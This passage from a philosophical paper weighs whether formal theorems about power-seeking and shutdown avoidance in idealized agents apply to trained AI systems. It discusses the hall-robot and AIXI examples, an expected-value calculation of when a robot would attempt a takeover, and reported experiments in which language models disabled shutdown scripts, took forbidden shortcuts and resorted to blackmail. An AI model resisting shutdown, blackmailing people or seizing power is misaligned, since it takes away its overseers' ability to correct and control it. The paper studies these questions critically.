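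The fourth step is to look for conditions under which the theorem doesn't apply. The most important is training that favours some goals over their swapped versions. Another is a decision rule that partly ignores the goal, like that of the quantilizer that copied an obedient predecessor and usually switched itself off regardless of its goal.

### Does agreement between models count as evidence?

Even a drive marked positive in every column might be absent from real systems. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this problem for Levins's method in 1993. In Weisberg's summary of their argument, modellers may know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A shared result is guaranteed to be true only in the first case. In the other two, agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" (Orzack and Sober, quoted by Houkes and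 colleagues) rather than anything about the world.

The models of agents seem to belong to the second case, because no real system has a perfect map and an optimal policy, and none has AIXI's unlimited computing power.

In ecology, Volterra's equations and their later variants describe the same populations, so at most one of them can be exactly right. A maximizer and a satisficer, however, are different machines, and someone could build both. To find out only which kinds of agent would have a given drive, we can read the table without treating agreement among the models as evidence. Orzack and Sober's problem applies again when people use these models to predict a system that none of them describes, such as a future language-model agent.

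Levins replied that observation enters his method when modellers choose the core of a model and again when they test its predictions. He wrote that the purpose of comparing models is to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding the system. By that standard, the theorems about agents have been useful, because they show that we can often understand an agent without knowing how well it chooses or how patient it is, though we still need to know how it got its goal.

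Weisberg agreed that comparing models doesn't confirm a robust theorem, but he argued that the theorem is supported by what he calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of system at all. Biologists trust equations of population growth partly because such equations have made correct predictions before. Markov decision processes have similar support, since they represent many games well enough for engineers to train programs to play them. But that success concerns what a program learns from a given reward function, so it doesn't support an assumption about how often each possible goal arises.

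### Assumptions that stay the same

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they regard as "a method of discovery rather than confirmation". Modellers usually replace a few false assumptions and leave others in place, so a result that the models share may come from an assumption that nobody has varied.

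One example comes from auction theory. Roughly stated, the revenue equivalence theorem is that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue under certain conditions. The result no longer holds if the bidders' valuations depend on one another. Likewise, a theorem about power-seeking can hold for many decision rules and still depend entirely on what it assumes about goals.

*Robustness Redux*, by Odenbaugh, presents the criticism as a dilemma. If the assumption that replaces a worrying idealization is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and did not need robustness. If it is another idealization, the worry remains. Turner and Tadepalli's change from perfect maximizers to noisy choosers is an example of the second case, because a noisy chooser is also an idealization of a trained network.

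Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that this standard is too high, since no model except reality itself could avoid every false assumption. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism a model is about, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. For example, economists explain why firms cluster partly by low transport costs. Some of their models assume the cost rises linearly with distance, while others assume part of the cargo melts on the way like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but economists have no reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. If firms cluster in both models, the result probably doesn't depend on the exact form of the cost.

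This is a good defence of what Turner and Tadepalli did. Perfect maximization, like the melting cargo, was a convenient assumption that turned out not to matter. The symmetry of goals is much closer to a substantial assumption, and Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness supports a theorem only if its substantial assumptions are at least reasonably realistic. They say robustness analysis succeeded in the case of the auction theorem because it showed that the result depended on an assumption known to be false. The same seems true of theorems that apply symmetric goals to trained systems.

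Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, defend robustness in another way. If a set of idealizations covers every possibility and a result holds under each of them, modellers can accept the result without knowing which idealization is closest to the truth. This works for the discount rate when the options contain exact copies, because the theorem covers every rate between 0 and 1. It doesn't work for the sign of AIXI's rewards, because all-positive and all-negative rewards lead to opposite predictions about survival. Nor does it work for the distribution of goals, because the theorems cover symmetric distributions and leave out most others.

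### Ruling out other explanations

Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that agreement among results supports a hypothesis when each new result rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. Margherita Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, illustrates this with the jittery motion that Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in water. One early explanation was that the pollen had a sexual drive. Later experimenters ruled this out by observing the same motion in inorganic particles, which left molecular collisions as a better explanation.

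The theorems about agents have ruled out rival explanations in a similar way. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also tends to avoid shutdown, so perfect rationality can't be the reason agents in these models do so. The remaining explanation is that symmetric goals and extra options together produce the result. On Schupbach's account, the theorems therefore help explain the models' behaviour, but the explanation they support makes it doubtful that they apply to trained systems.

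Harris argues that Schupbach's account often doesn't let us infer facts about the world from models. The grains moved in the actual world, so real molecules could explain their motion. But two theorems agree in what Harris calls "model land", and a fact about real agents can't by itself explain that agreement. The hypothesis would have to be that real agents have the drive and that both models detect it for the right reasons. If the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system, either at most one of them is adequate, which makes the hypothesis false, or their differences don't matter to the result. If the differences don't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so its agreement rules nothing out.

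The second possibility is like a detective questioning people who have all committed to giving the same answer. Once the first has named a suspect, the others add no evidence. Several theorems about agents come close to this because they share an argument that pairs each goal with a version in which outcomes are swapped. Anyone who understood the first proof could have expected a similar one for another decision rule that treats outcomes symmetrically.

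Agreement can still be valuable without an explanation. Another of Harris's detectives knows that exactly one person in a room saw the murder, but not who. As more people independently name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness would name him too. The same reasoning works for models if they cover enough of the plausible assumptions that at least one model is adequate.

Several theorems add less confidence when they share an argument than when they are independent. Suppose each of five theorems has a 20% chance of resting on assumptions that fit future AI systems. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one theorem fits would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five fit or fail together because they all assume symmetric goals, the probability stays at 20%.

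The models are partly independent of one another. Tarsney's proof for a branch that includes all the options of another doesn't assume symmetry, and neither do the free-information theorem and the theorem about realistic agents. However, these proofs support different rows of the table, so the other rows still depend on the symmetry assumption they share.

### Small gains in confidence

Lehtinen's forthcoming *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* offers a more modest defence. Modellers who derive a result from a new combination of assumptions should become more confident that the assumptions they kept are necessary for it, and should conclude that any they dropped are not. The gain is large only if they had seriously suspected that a dropped assumption was necessary.

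McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a proof establishes only a logical truth, so accounts of this kind can't explain how anyone learns from robustness. Lehtinen replies that the objection assumes reasoners already know every logical consequence of every model, which real modellers don't. The history of power-seeking theorems fits this reply. The first ones concerned optimal policies, and it was reasonable to suspect that the tendency to seek power depended on optimality until Turner and Tadepalli derived it without that assumption.

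Finding the same result across several models can increase confidence in it, but that confidence may have started very low. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, in reply to an earlier paper by Harris, distinguishes such an increase from high confidence. A small increase doesn't require independent models, but high confidence requires modellers to deal with every false assumption. The theorems about agents justify only the increase, because modellers haven't yet dealt with the assumption about goals.

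Lehtinen adds that this kind of gain is non-empirical, since it strengthens the link between assumptions and a result without showing that either is true. Evidence can support the result indirectly if the same assumptions also lead to something people have observed. Climate models, for example, use rising carbon dioxide to derive both past warming, which scientists have measured, and future warming, so the measurements lend some support to the forecast. When modellers leave out the extra carbon dioxide, the models do not produce the observed warming of about 1 °C.

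Models of agents can pass a version of that second test. If training fixes how much a robot values obedience and work, swapped goals are no longer equally likely, and the prediction that it will avoid shutdown can disappear. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on the symmetry assumption. But the theorems have no equivalent of the temperature record. The experiments on language models did not test a prediction derived from symmetric goals, so their results give little support to that assumption or its other consequences.

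McLoone (2023) argues in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* that evidence for one result does not in general support another, but it can when the right probabilistic relations hold, as they do when the two results have a common cause. Kepler, for instance, could use data about the orbit of Mars to justify a claim about the orbit of the Earth. Suppose researchers showed that a language model resists shutdown because it works out that staying on will help with its task. This finding would make it more likely that the model would also seek resources, for the same reason. If the model resists because it imitates stories about rebellious machines, the finding would be much weaker evidence about whether it would seek resources.

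A failed derivation also doesn't show that a drive is absent. Lehtinen makes a related point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which mild preferences about neighbours are enough to divide a city. The model doesn't show that racism in city planning played no part in dividing real cities, because the same outcome can have several sufficient causes. Likewise, a trained system may avoid shutdown even if its goal doesn't resemble a random draw. The chess robot resists shutdown because its goal is to win more games, and we can predict that without counting other goals.

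Researchers could improve on the weakest assumption by measuring the goals that training produces. They could train many systems from different random starting points, put them in unfamiliar situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour, and record how often each goal appeared. Those frequencies could replace the symmetry assumption in the models. If they were accurate for the systems people build, this would be the favourable case in Odenbaugh's dilemma, where nobody needs the older models to agree.

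## Whether the models show what could happen or what does happen

Nobody has yet measured how often training produces each kind of goal, so nobody can use the models to estimate how common a convergent drive will be in real systems. The models may still show that such a drive is possible. The value of that result depends on what kind of possibility they establish and on what a how-possibly explanation is, which philosophers dispute.

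### Unfinished explanations, or answers to another question

For Brandon, a how-possibly explanation differs from a how-actually explanation only in having less of the evidence it needs. Carl Craver also requires a how-actually explanation to get the mechanism right. In Bokulich's account of the debate in *Models and Explanation* (2017), Craver treats a how-possibly model as a loosely constrained guess, whereas a how-actually model correctly describes the parts that produce the phenomenon and what each part does. His example, in *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006), is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley derived many electrical features of nerve cells from their equations, but Craver argues that the equations left out the underlying mechanism and so did not explain those features. By his standard, a theorem about power-seeking could correctly predict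 that a system will resist shutdown without explaining why it does.

Patrick Forber thinks how-possibly explanations answer different questions from how-actually ones. A "global" how-possibly explanation shows that some process could produce a certain result in an idealized population. A "local" one shows that a known process could have produced something biologists have observed, given what they know about the real population. The theorems about Markov decision processes are like Forber's global explanations, since they concern idealized agents rather than any particular system. For a local explanation, researchers would have to show that means-end reasoning could have led a particular language model to resist shutdown, given everything they know about how it was trained and tested.

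Bokulich suspects that global and local explanations are two ends of a spectrum. She bases her own view on tiger bush, vegetation that grows in regular stripes in dry places such as southwest Niger. The stripes appear with many kinds of plants and soils, and several idealized models reproduce them. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich, 2014), she argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how abstractly scientists describe what they want to explain. A mechanism described in outline is easier to confirm than one described in detail, so scientists can have a how-actually explanation of the stripes in outline while every detailed version remains how-possibly.

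This fits the shutdown experiments well. There is fairly good evidence that some language models resisted because shutdown would have interrupted their task. The more detailed explanations, that they reasoned about this or that they had merely acquired a habit of finishing tasks, are still how-possibly explanations.

*How to Explain How-Possibly* also requires a how-possibly explanation to help the listener imagine how something could happen, as well as know that it could. Omohundro's chess robot example does this for people who can't see why a machine without fear would resist being switched off.

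### Which kind of possibility?

In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018), Verreault-Julien separates the two kinds of explanation by what they claim:

How-actually: *p* because *q*

How-possibly: ◇(*p* because *q*)

Here *p* is the thing to explain, *q* is the proposed explanation, and ◇ means "it is possible that". The two claims need different evidence. People can have excellent evidence that *q* could bring about *p* but no evidence that it did, or even good evidence that something else did.

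Whether the models show what could happen also depends on what "possible" means. In *Understanding With Models*, Verreault-Julien compares two solid spheres, each more than a kilometre across, one made of gold and the other of uranium. The laws of nature allow the gold sphere, even if none exists, but rule out the uranium one because a chain reaction would start before it got that big. Both spheres are logically possible, as is Kipling's story that the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!", so logical possibility alone tells us little.

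Verreault-Julien requires both *p* and *q* to be causally possible in a causal how-possibly explanation. AIXI fails this test if we take it literally, because no physical machine could run it. The theorem that AIXI seeks death when all its rewards are negative is mathematically sound, but to apply it to machines we would also need to show that some program a computer can run would behave the same way.

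The robot in the hall passes easily, because a programmer could write it in a few lines, and the program would avoid the switch whenever the workshop had the higher reward. Researchers who model cities or fish stocks can't do the same, because they can't build a real city or sea from their equations. But the robot program would demonstrate only what a very simple agent can do in a very simple world.

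Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff draw another distinction, between epistemic and objective possibility. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. For example, it is epistemically possible that a sealed box contains a ring if you don't know that the jeweller forgot to put one in. Something is objectively possible if the things involved are capable of it, regardless of what anyone knows. It is objectively possible for a mug to break, even if it stays safely on a shelf and never does.

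People who say that a future AI might wipe out humanity are often making the first kind of claim, which is easy to defend partly because they know so little about future systems. The claim that a program can avoid a switch without any wish to survive is of the second kind. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* points out that it is puzzling how we can learn about the world from very simple models that no confirmed theory supports. Building the program solves this puzzle for the hall robot, but not for a system far more capable than any in existence.

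### Claims that a single model can refute

Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Appraising Non-Representational Models* that we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in some claim about the world. Even a model that doesn't represent any real thing can do this if the claim is that something is impossible or necessary. One of his examples is Schelling's model of segregation. Many people had believed that a city could become segregated only if its residents had racist preferences, and the model showed that a wish not to be in the minority could be enough. Grüne-Yanoff suggests that a policymaker who learned this might choose different policies against segregation.

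The hall robot also shows that an agent can resist shutdown without being built to want survival. Its reward depends only on which room it is in, and it avoids the switch because the reward is in the workshop. Developers therefore can't ensure that a system is safe just by giving it no survival instinct.

Other models are counterexamples to the opposite claim, that every capable agent must resist shutdown. In an example from Thorstad, an agent's reward is 3 for being shut down and at most 2 for anything else, so the best policy is to shut down immediately, however patient the agent is. This agent arguably values shutdown for itself, but two others allow shutdown under the right conditions without valuing it that way. Thornley's neutral agent wants only paperclips, and the robot in the off-switch game wants whatever its operator wants. Nobody has yet shown that a highly capable system could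 have neutral preferences, and Cullen and colleagues' training moved language models only part of the way toward them.

None of this refutes Bostrom's thesis that *many* agents are likely to share certain means. We can't tell from one robot that resists and one that complies whether nearly all agents would resist or hardly any. Omohundro made a stronger claim, that systems of any design will have the drives unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent whose goal happens to favour being off is a counterexample, because it has no drive to survive even if nobody set out to counteract one.

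The theorems that count reward functions are meant to show more than a single possibility. *Elucidating and embedding* (Reinhard, 2025) distinguishes how-possibly explanations that demonstrate a possible process from those that show where something fits in a suitably constrained space of possibilities. The hall robot example demonstrates a process, while Turner and colleagues' theorems place shutdown avoidance in a space of possible goals and show that it takes up at least as much of that space as its opposite. In Reinhard's terms, critics of the theorems object that a space containing every rearrangement of the rewards isn't suitably constrained.

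### Can these models inform arguments about extinction?

Refuting a claim about switches is a long way from showing that AI could end humanity. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need in order to help with the larger question. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, and they take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine has four steps:

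1. People's attempts to specify what they value will be imperfect.
2. An agent with a wrongly specified goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail, because the world offers many ways around them.

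A model can be inaccurate and still useful for testing an argument, but it has to include whatever the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't help settle that dispute, however precise the model is in other respects.

They derive one condition from each step of the argument and add two general ones. They mention that simple Markov decision processes meet the last condition but don't check the others for the models discussed here. The table applies all six conditions to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe of regions and to the robot in the hall.

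| Condition | Regions | Hall robot |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller tried to make it reasonably accurate about the thing studied | Doubtful: the rules for resources are very abstract | No: the building is only an illustration |
| "Human", "harm" and similar concepts are not basic units | No: people are just a label on one region | No: every state is a basic unit |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | Yes | No: it can only move around |
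| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Partly: the agent can strip the people's region, but no rule says what they need to live | No: there are no people |
| The world contains at least one of the listed ways around restrictions | No | Partly: the switch is on the map, but the robot's policy and reward are not |
| Experts could find the best strategies and prove that they are best | Yes, in the Bit Universe | Yes |

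The fifth condition requires at least one of four features: other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that exist entirely inside the environment, or workings the designer didn't know about. The farmer whose defences are just a number doesn't count as an agent that reacts flexibly.

The regions model does better because Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed it to study how agents take resources. It is useful for the second step of the argument, and the hall robot is useful for one part of the fourth, where the restriction is an off switch. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into smaller problems and studying each with a manageable model. But neither model can be used to test the whole argument, and combining their results doesn't solve this, because neither model includes people.

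The theorems hold for every finite Markov decision process, including one detailed enough to contain people, factories and governments, so a defender could propose applying them to a more realistic model. But the theorem about acts applies only if the options after staying on contain a copy of the options after shutdown. This is easy to check for a building with six states, but nobody could check it for a model of the whole world. Adding that much detail would therefore help the model meet the first five conditions but make it fall short on the sixth.

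Kovarik and colleagues expect this difficulty to be general, because each condition seems to make a model more complicated. The real world meets every condition except the sixth, but we can't rely on experiments instead, because we shouldn't test whether a system would cause extinction unless we are already confident that it wouldn't. They conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. That seems right for the argument as a whole but too pessimistic about its parts, because researchers can safely test whether today's systems get around restrictions. Even a perfect model of the argument wouldn't show whether any real system will pursue a goal to the extreme that the hypothesis describes.

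### From resisting shutdown to seizing power

Thorstad thinks the theorems support the wrong premise of the argument for catastrophe, and calls this premise shifting. Joe Carlsmith argues first that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and then that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity. An obvious objection to the second step is that people would switch such systems off. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to answer that objection, but it assumes a system that is already seeking power over people and gives no reason to expect one.

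Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that their measure of power captures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. An agent could want power in this sense in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't contain the missing premise. But resisting shutdown can lead to seizing power if people keep trying to switch the agent off, and he accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for staying on. Whether a takeover would be worth it depends on the alternatives. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every year it runs and cares about nothing else. If it leaves people alone, there is a 1% chance each year that they will switch it off, so it can expect to run for about 100 years. A successful takeover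 would let it run for 1,000 years, and a failed one would get it shut down at once.

If the robot counts all years equally, it attempts a takeover when the chance of success is above 10%. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, leaving people alone is worth about 9.2 and a successful takeover about 10, so the chance of success has to be above 92%. Both robots would avoid an off switch if that were easy to do. Concluding that this leads to catastrophe requires further premises about how patient the agent is, how likely it is to win and how little it cares about people, and the theorems don't provide any of these.

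### Is a possibility enough to justify precautions?

Someone who accepts all these criticisms might still reply that a possibility is enough to justify precautions when the stakes are this high. People install smoke alarms without first showing that their own kitchen will catch fire. If an advanced system could resist shutdown and then do irreversible harm, it would be foolish to insist on proof that it will before acting.

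This is a good reply to anyone who wants to do nothing until the matter is settled, but it doesn't show how much we should do. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster. If the chance is one in a thousand, the safeguard is worth up to a two-thousandth of the loss the disaster would cause. If the chance is one in a billion, it is worth up to a two-billionth. Knowing only that the disaster is possible, we can't tell which case we are in. A precaution could also do great harm, for instance by delaying a system that would have prevented a pandemic, so we need some reason to think that one danger is more likely than the other.

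Thorstad similarly says that the level of concern about AI risk needs "a correspondingly strong argument". As examples of that concern, he cites the 2023 British summit on AI risk, a bill in California, and a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. Money and attention devoted to AI could have gone to poverty, global health or climate change.

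The models offer more than a bare possibility because they identify conditions that people can look for, such as a goal that extends past the moment of shutdown and neighbours too weak to defend themselves. That is enough to justify modest precautions aimed at those conditions, such as including more shutdown requests in training, keeping several independent ways to stop a system, and testing whether it uses forbidden means when they would help. Drastic measures, such as giving up a useful technology for decades, need an estimate of how likely the disaster is, and no theorem about randomly chosen goals can provide one for trained systems.

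### What would show that a drive is at work

A how-actually explanation needs an event to explain. Thomas Reydon, a critic of Forber, described global how-possibly explanations as "genuine explanations in need of explananda", meaning that they still lack something to explain. The power-seeking theorems also lacked something to explain when Turner and colleagues published them. Experiments have since produced some events to explain, in which language models disabled shutdown scripts or took forbidden shortcuts. People can forecast a future catastrophe but can't yet explain it, and how-actually explanations of smaller events would improve the forecast.

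A system can have a drive and do what the drive would lead us to expect without the drive being the cause. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues this in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, using Schelling's model of segregation. Even if the residents of a divided city have the model's mild preferences for neighbors like themselves, those preferences may not be the reason for the division, because stronger preferences or housing discrimination might have divided the city anyway. Similarly, if somebody smashes a fragile but well-packaged mug with enormous force, the mug's fragility isn't why it breaks.

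A language model could likewise be capable of protecting itself to achieve a goal, yet ignore a particular shutdown order because it misread it. The usual way to test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. Agents almost stopped taking a permitted shortcut when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made it useless, which supports a means-end explanation. But when Lynch and colleagues removed the explicit goal from their blackmail scenario, most models still resorted to blackmail, which counts against such an explanation.

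This test can mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If a model would resist shutdown to finish its task, and would also resist because it imitates fictional machines, it will still resist when experimenters remove only the task. They have to remove each cause separately and then both together. If resistance stops only when both are gone, they will have shown that either cause could produce it, but not which one did in the original run.

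To show why a system actually resists shutdown, researchers would have to look inside it, as Craver's standard requires. They could search for internal activity that represents shutdown as an obstacle to the task, suppress it, and see whether the resistance stops while the system's other abilities remain. Thorstad notes that even current systems are hard to interpret, so for now such evidence may be available only for the coarse explanations that Bokulich thinks are easiest to confirm.

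Bokulich also requires a "justificatory step", in which scientists specify where a model applies and how far they can trust it there. For a model of convergent drives, they would specify which training methods, tasks and levels of ability it covers. If researchers showed that an agent took a shortcut in a ten-minute office task because the shortcut was useful, they would have a how-actually explanation of that act. To expect the same agent to seize resources during a project lasting months, they would need evidence that it chooses its means the same way when it has more time, more power and more to lose.
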